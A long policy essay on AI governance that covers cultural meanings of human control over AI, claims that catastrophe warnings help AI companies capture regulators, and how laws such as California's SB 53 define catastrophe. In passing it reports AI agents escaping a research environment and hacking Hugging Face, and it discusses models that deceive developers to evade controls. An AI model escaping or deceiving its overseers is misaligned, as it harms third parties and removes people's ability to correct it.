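| Self-government: a people decides for itself how AI affects its life | A Māori community sets the terms on which anyone may train a model on its language | They demand it | Partly, because laws against dangerous AI need governments able to enforce them |

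The case for human correction of AI assumes only that people make mistakes when they build AI, and that some of those mistakes would be disastrous if nobody could undo them. It doesn't assume that humans are superior. Similarly, a junior surgeon works under supervision because nobody yet knows how good she is, not because her supervisor owns her.

One objection is that correcting an AI system becomes domination when the power to correct it is unlimited. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, define domination as a power to interfere at will, whether or not anyone uses it. On this view, even a kind master dominates his slave. If an AI system had interests of its own, an owner who could rewrite it at will would dominate it, even if the owner never rewrote it.

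The objection doesn't apply to systems without interests, and nobody knows whether any AI system has them. If some do, the republican answer is to put the power to stop or change them under rules. The law could specify who may use that power and on what grounds, and require them to give reasons. This would answer much of the complaint about mastery without giving machines a veto. It would also protect people from owners who use AI against them, which is closer to what Pechawis fears.

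Self-government can conflict with the other kinds of control. A country might use its independence to build a dangerous system and refuse inspections. A government could claim to protect a people's values while using AI to spy on those who don't share them. A treaty that secured only the ability to correct AI systems would not help a people whose schools depend on a foreign company's models.

### What governments mean by human control

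Burnham's call of 30 November 2026 mixes the three meanings of control. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails for his proposed compact. The first is that AI "does what we want" and that people can notice its faults and intervene. The power to notice faults and intervene is correction. Doing "what we want" sounds more like dominion, though it could simply mean that AI should work properly, and it doesn't specify who "we" are. Burnham also said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. This is a claim about self-government, and a government without elections could hardly sign it as written.

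The remaining guardrails would require developers to be open about risks and report incidents, let independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and keep AI away from "bad actors". None of these depends on seeing humans as masters of nature. A Cree elder or a Chinese engineer could want the maker of a dangerous machine to report accidents for the same reasons as anyone else.

China's government has used similar language for years. In 2021, an expert committee under its science ministry published ethical norms saying that people should be able to suspend an AI system at any time and that AI should always be under human control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 repeated the demand for human control. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

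A government's statements are poor evidence of a culture's values. Chinese officials have political reasons to want technology they can control, and both governments may have borrowed phrases from international discussions. But these texts show that the demand is acceptable to a state with a different political system and different philosophical traditions. They are also compatible with Ge and colleagues' results, since the surveys asked about tutors and home managers, while the leaders were discussing nuclear weapons.

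The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the continent's main human rights treaty, provides a better test because its *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021) appeals to both Ubuntu and human control. The Commission asks governments to consider African values, including Ubuntu and "freedom from domination of one people by another". It also says that AI with far-reaching consequences for people "must remain under meaningful human control", and that this norm should become a human rights principle. It recalls a 2018 statement on autonomous weapons in which African states called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" for humans to give up control to machines.

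In 2015, the Commission had already applied this norm to weapons that select human targets. In its *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), it describes itself as the first regional intergovernmental human rights body to endorse the idea. It also criticizes discussions of AI ethics for often putting Western frameworks first, and warns that dependence on imported systems could leave African countries open to foreign influence. The Commission thus treats human control and independence from rich countries as complementary aims.

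Yilma objects that the resolution doesn't explain how Ubuntu differs from other communal values, and that freedom from domination is a universal principle rather than an African one. This objection weakens the Commission's claim to speak for a distinct African ethics. It also supports the view that the ideal of human control is shared across cultures, because the Commission based its demand for human control on principles that people elsewhere already accept.

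### Limits among relatives

Relational traditions generally don't let members of a community do as they please. Lewis and colleagues quote the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who thought that respect for other forms of life consists of self-discipline and covenants "on a mutually agreeable basis". The Lakota ceremony for making someone a relative obliges that person to provide gifts and a feast, and to consider beforehand whether they can afford to. By that standard, a company that releases a system it doesn't understand has failed in self-discipline, whether or not the machine has duties of its own.

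The African Charter likewise gives individuals duties to their communities, and the Commission's study argues that these apply to people and companies that develop AI. Relational ideas can also make consent rules stricter. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) notes that data about one person affects others, which the usual model of individual consent ignores. For example, a man who gives a company his genetic data also reveals something about his sister, so the company must answer to her as well if her interests count.

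People can restrain someone they regard as kin. A family may take the car keys from a grandfather whose sight is failing and still love him. Permanently switching off a relative would be harder to justify. Jecker and co-authors defend an African relational account of the moral standing of social robots, which they think many Western theories miss. If a machine can acquire moral standing through its relationships, owning it is not reason enough to destroy it.

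Deloria's mutual covenants pose a harder problem for safety policy, because a covenant is worth little unless both sides keep it. Nobody can yet reliably distinguish an AI system that intends to keep a promise from one that says it does because training rewarded that answer. People who want a relationship of equals with AI therefore have a reason to keep the power to correct it for now, so that they don't become the weaker side, as Indigenous nations did in their treaties with the United States.

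This argument gives no reason to keep that power forever. If people could one day verify that a system was trustworthy, and had reason to think it had interests, insisting that humans must always control it would look much more like the mastery Plumwood described. A compact could avoid this by requiring that people be able to stop any system not yet shown to be safe, and by letting later generations decide what they owe to systems shown to be safe.

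## The charge that catastrophe warnings serve powerful companies

If people must be able to stop any AI system that has not yet been shown to be safe, the job of showing that the most capable models are safe falls mostly to the companies that built them, since they have the test results, the computers and the engineers with the necessary knowledge. The heads of several of these companies also warn that AI could cause human extinction. Critics on the left and the right think such warnings make the companies more powerful, but they disagree about how and want opposite remedies.

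### Fear as advertising

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, gives the left's version of this charge. He notes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are also building it, and argues that they gain from the warnings. Investors usually want profits, but they may make an exception for a company that seems to be building humanity's last invention. He thinks this helps explain why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI.

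The warnings also let the builders portray themselves as "reluctant guardians". If superintelligence is coming anyway and a careless rival might build it first, a company can describe its own haste as a duty. Such warnings also leave decisions to engineers and the companies that employ them, because few citizens feel able to argue about how to align a superintelligence, whereas most can form a view on whether the police should use facial recognition.

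O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. This is good evidence about who controls OpenAI but weaker evidence about the effect of warnings, since Microsoft would have had the same money and computers even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

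*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) compares the fear of AI to a moral panic. In a typical panic, politicians and newspapers exaggerate the threat from a marginal group, such as teenagers or drug users. With AI, the heads of the leading companies raise the alarm about their own product, and anyone who believes a product could destroy civilization must also believe it is extremely powerful. Luccioni and LaCroix think protesters can unintentionally help these companies by treating "AI" as a single menacing thing.

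They also argue that talk of uncontrollable AI protects companies from blame. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had developed escaped a research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that the agents' "rogue" behaviour drew attention away from OpenAI's security failures. They are right that OpenAI is responsible. But people who fear a loss of control had predicted this kind of incident, and most of them would also want the company held responsible.

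Some investors dislike the catastrophe warnings, which counts against the theory that they are advertising. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei in August 2026 for turning the public against AI, which had fed opposition to new data centres. Anthropic's sales also have a simpler explanation than its warnings. They were then running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025, partly because of strong demand for its coding tools. A bank that buys a coding tool to save its programmers time has little reason to care whether the maker expects a catastrophe. Warnings may have mattered more in earlier years, when AI companies had less to sell and raised money on what they might build.

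### The accusation against Anthropic

Critics on the right complain that frightened officials will write rules that only the largest companies can follow. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Two weeks earlier, California had adopted Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

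Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who had written that AI is more grown than made and that people do not fully understand it. If Sacks is right, fears like Clark's lead to strict rules that make start-ups and developers of open models give up, so the public ends up buying AI from fewer companies.

A more careful version of the charge doesn't assume that anyone is lying. R Street, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in an old story about regulation. The Baptists campaign for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they sincerely think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers quietly support them because they profit when the ban closes the legal shops for a day.

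A week after Sacks's post, Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its burden. The argument resumed in August 2026, when Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. A spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, repeated the charge of regulatory capture. He warned that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He said models would wait in long queues for approval, while China imposed no such delay.

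Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies, including itself, and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported apply only to the most advanced models or exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. He thinks AI concentrates economic power mainly because training and running it takes so much computing.

Kahn sides with Amodei on regulation. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though each must follow food safety and labour rules that large chains can more easily afford. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but restaurants are cheap to open. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so losing two or three of them would matter far more than losing two or three restaurants.

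O'Sullivan and Sacks both think that AI companies use fear to gain power, but O'Sullivan suggests requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, which is close to the rule Sacks is trying to prevent.

### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the industry at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and the industry's influence caused it. By this definition, a company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has not captured them.

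In a 2025 paper summarized by the Longterm Wiki, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) cites Metcalf for the reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

Officials who don't understand a system have to ask the people who built it. Those people may answer honestly and still recommend their own company's methods as best practice, and a rival with a different design or less money would struggle to copy those methods. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that regulatory capture need not involve corruption.

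Companies and governments also hire each other's staff, a practice known as the revolving door. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements, according to an expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. An official who hopes for such a job may treat a future employer leniently even without a bribe.

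The public, meanwhile, has little reason to resist. Suppose a rule costs each of 340 million Americans 50 cents and gives the total, $170 million, to one company. The company will readily spend a few million dollars on lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write to Congress over 50 cents.

Some compliance costs are the same for every company. Suppose a safety plan, tests and lawyers cost $5 million a year.

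| Company's yearly revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% |
| $100 million | 5% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% |

The largest company could easily pay the bill, but the smallest would probably close. A rule that costs large companies money can therefore still protect them from competition if it costs their rivals proportionally more.

Dickinson thinks something like this happened with California's privacy law of 2018. A property developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own bill before voters could adopt his. They relied partly on wording from lobbyists, and the industry won vague definitions and exceptions. In its assessment of the law, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Dickinson doesn't think anyone acted in bad faith, and he accepts that the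 law gave people real new rights. He would rather leave most new technology to courts and existing law, but courts mainly compensate people after an injury, and that remedy would not work for extinction.

### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53 limits the problem of fixed costs with two thresholds. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million the previous year.

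The law requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about a new model, report serious safety incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing staff who warn of catastrophic dangers. Large developers must also publish and follow a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines by deaths and damage. These large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require anyone to get permission before releasing a model.

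The first threshold alone excludes nearly every start-up. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A ten-person company that builds a legal assistant on another company's model falls far below the threshold.

The second threshold protects a young company that has raised enough money to train a large model but has few customers. If a plan costs $5 million, no company required to write one spends more than 1% of its revenue on it. That share is still 20 times larger for a company with $500 million in revenue than for one with $10 billion, but the expense is unlikely to drive either out of business.

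These protections could weaken. As computing gets cheaper, much smaller companies will eventually be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, though the revenue threshold would still exempt them from the heaviest duties. Under the law, a state department reviews the definitions every year. Other states may also want different plans, and Sacks has a point here. Twenty separate plans at $5 million each would cost $100 million, a fifth of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million, even if each law looked reasonable by itself.

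The thresholds answer Sacks's complaint by exempting start-ups, but they don't address the suspicion that large companies have shaped rules that are too weak and easy for them to meet. Under SB 53, companies write their own safety plans, and Anthropic had published one in 2023. An expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to adopt what they already do, because they then avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

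### What companies have lobbied for

If AI companies were using fear to obtain strict rules, they should have supported such rules when legislators proposed them. In 2023 some did, at least in public. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that Altman and Amodei both endorsed approval regulation, in which a company cannot sell a product until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe. American regulators already require this approval for new drugs and aircraft designs.

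Altman's support didn't extend to every law. In May 2023, days before he signed the extinction statement, he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the 2024 California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before AI systems are released would be disastrous.

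Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In early 2024 they interviewed 17 experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that companies would secure weak rules or none, and only three mentioned companies using regulation to limit competition. One of them said that AI companies weren't trying to do this because they hadn't yet commercialized their products. They have since done so, and new interviews might produce a different answer.

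News coverage also suggests that companies mainly resist regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 articles, including 75 Reuters reports from around the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. They found 249 examples of what they consider mechanisms of regulatory capture. About half the articles contained an argument used to justify such capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation or is needless red tape.

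None of the 11 kinds of argument the researchers identified was a warning of extinction, even though their sample covered the months around the Bletchley summit, when such warnings were common. The coding took much judgement, and the two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. They might also have missed a company that used warnings to win favourable rules, because it would have looked like one that welcomed regulation.

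One of their other examples fits the left's version better. The industry helped to draft Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which became weaker over successive drafts until protections for human rights were optional. The code still required companies to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Leading companies were already studying that risk, so the requirement was less of a burden to them than new obligations on discrimination would have been. The example shows how companies could find rules about catastrophe easier to accept, though it doesn't prove that they sought those rules in place of protections for human rights.

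Companies have used fear of China more openly than fear of extinction to seek limits on rivals and fewer rules. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the American government to ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor that it called state-controlled. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and politicians use the fear of losing a race with China to argue against safety rules. OpenAI, for example, has warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". A company can also use this fear to ask for public money.

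Birhane and colleagues also say that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg formed a campaign group with tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. But the industry's groups did poorly in the November 2026 elections, while groups favouring AI safety did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

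Most of this record suggests that companies warn about catastrophe in general but oppose particular laws, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to win strict licensing. Anthropic is a partial exception because it has supported some binding rules, which is why Sacks singles it out.

### Licensing by negotiation

In June 2026 the administration that Sacks had served moved towards the sort of system he feared. An executive order proposed that companies voluntarily give officials access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New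 De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

The episode was a poor result for any strategy of regulatory capture. Anthropic, which Sacks had accused of using fear to gain a protected market, lost the use of its best products for almost three weeks.

The arrangement could still favour large companies later. Suppose two developers each wait 30 days for officials to finish their checks. One is a large company that has lawyers in Washington and keeps selling last year's model. The other is a start-up that can't yet sell its only product. It spends $20 million during the wait and may lose its next round of investment.

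Secrecy makes this worse. SB 53 has published thresholds, so a company can work out whether the law applies to it and a journalist can check whether the state treats everyone alike. The federal arrangement depends much more on what officials and companies agree in private. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November. Someone worried about capture should prefer a clear licensing law to an arrangement that works as a licence without officially being one.

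### When opponents quote the warnings

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity. The suit may fail, but it shows that critics of corporate power can use leaders' warnings as admissions against their companies.

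Six days later, the Center for AI Safety released a statement whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They object that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also criticized Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause development on its own. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress. Amodei had signed the same organization's extinction statement in 2023. Many of the sincere campaigners R Street calls Baptists had thus denounced a supposed bootlegger, a company said to back regulation for profit.

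Anthropic sold shares to the public the next day in the largest offering on record, and they closed 17% higher, so the statement didn't frighten investors away. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a headline about the company warning in a filing that AI may pose existential risks to humanity. Companies that sell shares in the United States have to disclose serious risks, and disclosure makes it harder for disappointed investors to sue them. A warning in a filing may therefore reflect legal caution more than salesmanship.

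### Motive, effect and truth

Why a company gives a warning, who gains from it, and whether it is true are separate questions.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from years of judging corporate claims that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is an experienced reporter's impression, but nobody outside Anthropic has much better evidence. Sincere warnings can still benefit the people who make them. Doctors, for example, may sincerely want long medical training to protect patients, but the resulting shortage of doctors still raises their pay. Albergotti also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are worried but thinks they do harm anyway, because a company that fears the technology and builds it regardless makes building it look acceptable.

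A self-serving warning can still be true. Companies that make smoke alarms want people to fear fires, and houses do burn down. But a company's motive affects how much its warning should change anyone's mind. The warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the company would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and thinks a company would be three times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an imaginary one. The warning should raise their odds from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. If the company would say the same thing either way because fear is good for business, the probability should stay at 5%.

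A self-serving warning of this kind should therefore be ignored, not treated as evidence that the danger is imaginary. The danger is better judged by other evidence, such as independent tests, incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and the views of researchers who hold no shares in the companies. Hinton, Bengio and the UN's scientific panel have raised concerns about losing control of AI, and Thorstad's objections to the arguments for such a danger don't depend on anyone's finances either.

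The charge is therefore most useful for judging remedies. If a company proposes a licence, officials should ask who could afford it. They should hire engineers of their own if a company says that only its engineers can judge the danger.

### How to find out who gains

Nobody has yet measured whether catastrophe warnings make large AI companies richer or safer from competition, but several kinds of data would help.

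- **Compliance costs.** California could ask developers what they spend on SB 53 and publish the figures by size of company.
- **Training runs.** If many developers stop just short of 10²⁶ operations, the law is probably discouraging them from growing. A steady flow of new companies across the line would suggest that it isn't much of a barrier.
- **Lobbying.** Researchers could compare the changes that companies requested, in private as well as in public, with the text that legislators adopted.
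- **Investors' reactions.** An experiment could show investors the same business plan with and without a warning of catastrophe and ask how much they would invest.

Researchers could use share prices to test the rival predictions of Sacks and Amodei. If a strict safety rule protects large developers, their shares should rise relative to the market on the day a legislature unexpectedly passes it, and smaller rivals' shares should fall. If Amodei is right about the rules he supports, the opposite should happen. Share prices move for many reasons, so researchers would need dozens of such days, and Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November 2026.

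The quickest test would be to publish how long each developer has waited for a decision under the federal arrangement and what officials asked it to change. Officials must know both, and grouping the records by company size would show whether small developers wait longer.

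## Which deaths count: thresholds in definitions of catastrophe

A safety law has to define the disasters that companies must try to prevent. Most definitions of catastrophe set a threshold in deaths, money or both. These thresholds can exclude disasters in small or poor countries, though they seem neutral because a death in Malawi counts as much as a death in California. A small nation could lose all its people without reaching some of the death thresholds, and damage reaches a billion dollars much faster where property is expensive.

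### From 50 casualties to 5 billion deaths

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set no exact threshold for a global catastrophe when they edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, because they saw no need for one yet. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's website for the book, 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would be too little to qualify, while 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage would be enough.

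Later researchers defined the threshold as a share of the world's population. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, chose about a tenth, though ScienceAlert quotes them as also including events with "a comparable impact". Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, call the loss of a tenth "global decimation". They reserve "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of a quarter within years or decades, along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They reason that humanity has lost a tenth of its population before, but never a quarter. They admit that both figures are partly arbitrary and that illness and cultural and economic losses also matter.

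Legislators have chosen far smaller numbers. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An earlier draft set it at 100 people (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). New York's law on frontier models also started at 100 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), but the amended text copies California's definition almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

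The European Union defines "systemic risk" in its AI Act without specifying a number of deaths. The term means the danger that a very capable model will cause serious, large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to meet the Act's requirements.

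OpenAI uses two definitions. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, written for its own purposes, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to satisfy the Californian and European rules, uses 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind (2025) refers to a heightened risk of "severe harm" without giving a number.

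| Definition | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10,000 deaths too few, 10 million enough | $10 billion too little, $10 trillion enough | Damage on a global scale |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | About 10% of humanity (820 million) | None | Or a comparable impact |
| Kemp and colleagues | 25% of humanity (about 2 billion) | None | Severe disruption of global systems as well |
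| Shulman and Thornley | 5 billion deaths | None | None |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property | One incident, of a listed kind |
| EU rules | None | None | Harm to health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Other criteria decide which risks OpenAI tracks |
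| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property | One incident |

A tenth of humanity is about 16 million times SB 53's figure. A company can therefore warn of "catastrophic risk" in a legal document without suggesting that civilization is in danger, and a journalist who confuses the two meanings will mislead readers by overstating or understating the danger.

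The laws also made OpenAI write down a lower threshold than its own. But its new framework mentions only deaths, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. A gas attack that blinded 60 people and killed nobody would meet the law's threshold. OpenAI's open-ended definition doesn't exclude such an attack, but staff who read only the framework could easily overlook it.

### Whole nations below the line

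With 8.2 billion people alive, 10% of humanity is 820 million. The Pacific island country of Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, so the death of everyone there would match the figure that Bostrom and Ćirković gave as too small. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed as many as 800,000 people, roughly a tenth of the country's population but only about 0.014% of humanity at the time. It would take more than a thousand genocides of that size to reach 820 million deaths.

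Even the death of everybody in Latin America and the Caribbean, about 660 million people, would fall short of 10% of the world's population. The death of everybody in Africa, about 1.5 billion people, would fall short of 25%. Any researcher would still call either one a global catastrophe, and the words "comparable impact" allow for that judgment. But the examples show that percentages alone reflect little of what people would lose.

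Hardly any event in recorded history has met the threshold of killing 10% of the world's population. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) put deaths from Covid-19 at between 7 million and 20 million. The higher figure is about a fortieth of that threshold. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at most 5.4% of humanity. The Black Death does meet the threshold, although their figure of more than half the world's population is one historians usually give for Europe alone.

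Researchers who use these definitions can reply that they are sorting disasters by size, and that a seismologist who calls an earthquake moderate isn't belittling the people it killed. This is a fair answer as long as the threshold is used only in research. But if a foundation funds only work on "global catastrophic risks", or a ministry sets up an office for them, the threshold also determines whose disasters get funding.

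Few of the people who set these thresholds live in the places whose disasters fall below them. Sundaram and Mani found that authors in the United States and Britain had produced 64.8% of the English-language publications on existential and global catastrophic risk, while authors in Africa had produced 1.1%. They searched academic databases, which miss much of the field's writing. A wider search might well change the exact shares, but it would have to find a great many papers by authors in Africa to narrow the gap much.

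### What SB 53 counts and leaves out

SB 53's figure of 50 is low enough to cover disasters the size of a bad train crash. The law is narrow for a different reason. A disaster counts only if the model did one of the following:

- gave expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
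- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that people could easily have found elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model made no material contribution. A fall in share value doesn't count as lost property. The table applies this wording to invented cases. No court has yet interpreted the wording, so the answers are based only on a plain reading.

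| Event | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| With a model's expert help, a terrorist makes nerve gas that badly injures 60 people | Yes | Weapons help, more than 50 casualties |
| An unsupervised AI agent steals $1.2 billion | Yes | Theft without human supervision |
| A criminal guides a model through each step of a cyberattack on hospitals, and 60 patients die | Probably not | A human supervised it |
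| A hospital's AI system misjudges patients after an earthquake, and 60 die | No | Not a listed kind of conduct |
| A chatbot encourages users to harm themselves, and 60 die over a year | No | Not a listed kind, and not one incident |
| A federal agency lawfully uses a model to choose targets, and 200 people die | No | Lawful federal activity |
| A program wrongly stops benefits for 40,000 families | No | Not a listed kind |

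The hospital system's mistakes after the earthquake kill 60 people, while the nerve gas injures 60 and kills nobody. SB 53 counts only the gas attack because it covers only harms caused in certain listed ways, so lowering the threshold from 50 casualties to 5 would still exclude the earthquake deaths. The list closely follows the dangers that AI safety researchers worry about most: weapons, crime by autonomous systems and loss of control. If SB 53 is partial to one community's concerns, that is mostly because of this list.

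Some duties apply well below 50 casualties. A developer must tell the state within 15 days if it loses control of a frontier model and even one person is hurt, or if someone steals the model and injury follows. Even if no one is hurt, it must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

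Legislators originally planned to require reports of more incidents that harmed nobody. The agents that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face presumably injured no one. As worded, the law would have required OpenAI to report the escape only if the agents had used the kind of deception it describes. That is a strange result for a law about loss of control, since near misses are the best warning anyone is likely to get.

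European rules are broader in some ways. A "serious incident" under the AI Act can be the death of one person or a breach of fundamental rights. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. However, the code names only four dangers that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, so even a definition without a numerical threshold can leave most present harms to a company's discretion.

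### Many small harms

Disaster researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction distinguishes intensive risk, which comes from severe and infrequent disasters, from extensive risk, which comes from frequent, minor and mostly local ones. A cyclone that kills 5,000 people in a night is an example of intensive risk, while floods that drown three or four people at a time in hundreds of towns, year after year, are an example of extensive risk.

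Minimum counts can leave extensive risk out of the record. EM-DAT, an international disaster database at the University of Louvain in Belgium, includes an event only if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help. A landslide that kills four villagers and leaves 60 homeless may meet none of these conditions. Three hundred such landslides could kill 1,200 people without adding an entry. DesInventar, another system, which many countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia use, has no minimum, so that officials can add up small losses.

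SB 53's single-incident rule works like EM-DAT's minimum. Suppose a model that advises doctors has a subtle fault that kills one patient in each of 500 hospitals. The total would be ten times the law's death threshold, but spread over 500 incidents. A lawyer for the families might argue that releasing the faulty model was itself one incident, since the law never defines the word. The argument would still fail, because bad medical advice isn't on the law's list.

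The rule has a practical justification. Investigators can usually work out what caused an explosion, but they need statistics to show that a program, rather than illness, killed 500 scattered patients. But drug regulators use statistics this way all the time. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Researchers later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. These cases did not come from a single incident, and doctors treating one patient at a time could hardly have noticed the pattern.

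Much of the work in this field favors sudden events over slow ones. Sundaram and Mani criticize a widely used definition of biological catastrophe for this preference, and mention work at Cambridge on whether infectious diseases that kill slowly could qualify as catastrophes. Kemp and colleagues, whose threshold is the death of a quarter of humanity, allow "years or decades" for those deaths, so a catastrophe need not be sudden.

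Developers show the same preference in how they treat political manipulation. A campaign that slightly misleads ten million voters is harmful mainly because it reaches so many people, and no single voter suffers a disaster. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI decided to handle mass manipulation through its terms of service and by watching for misuse after release, instead of treating it as a critical risk to test for beforehand. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, including that the harm would be immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A slow, reversible harm therefore does not qualify, however many people it affects.

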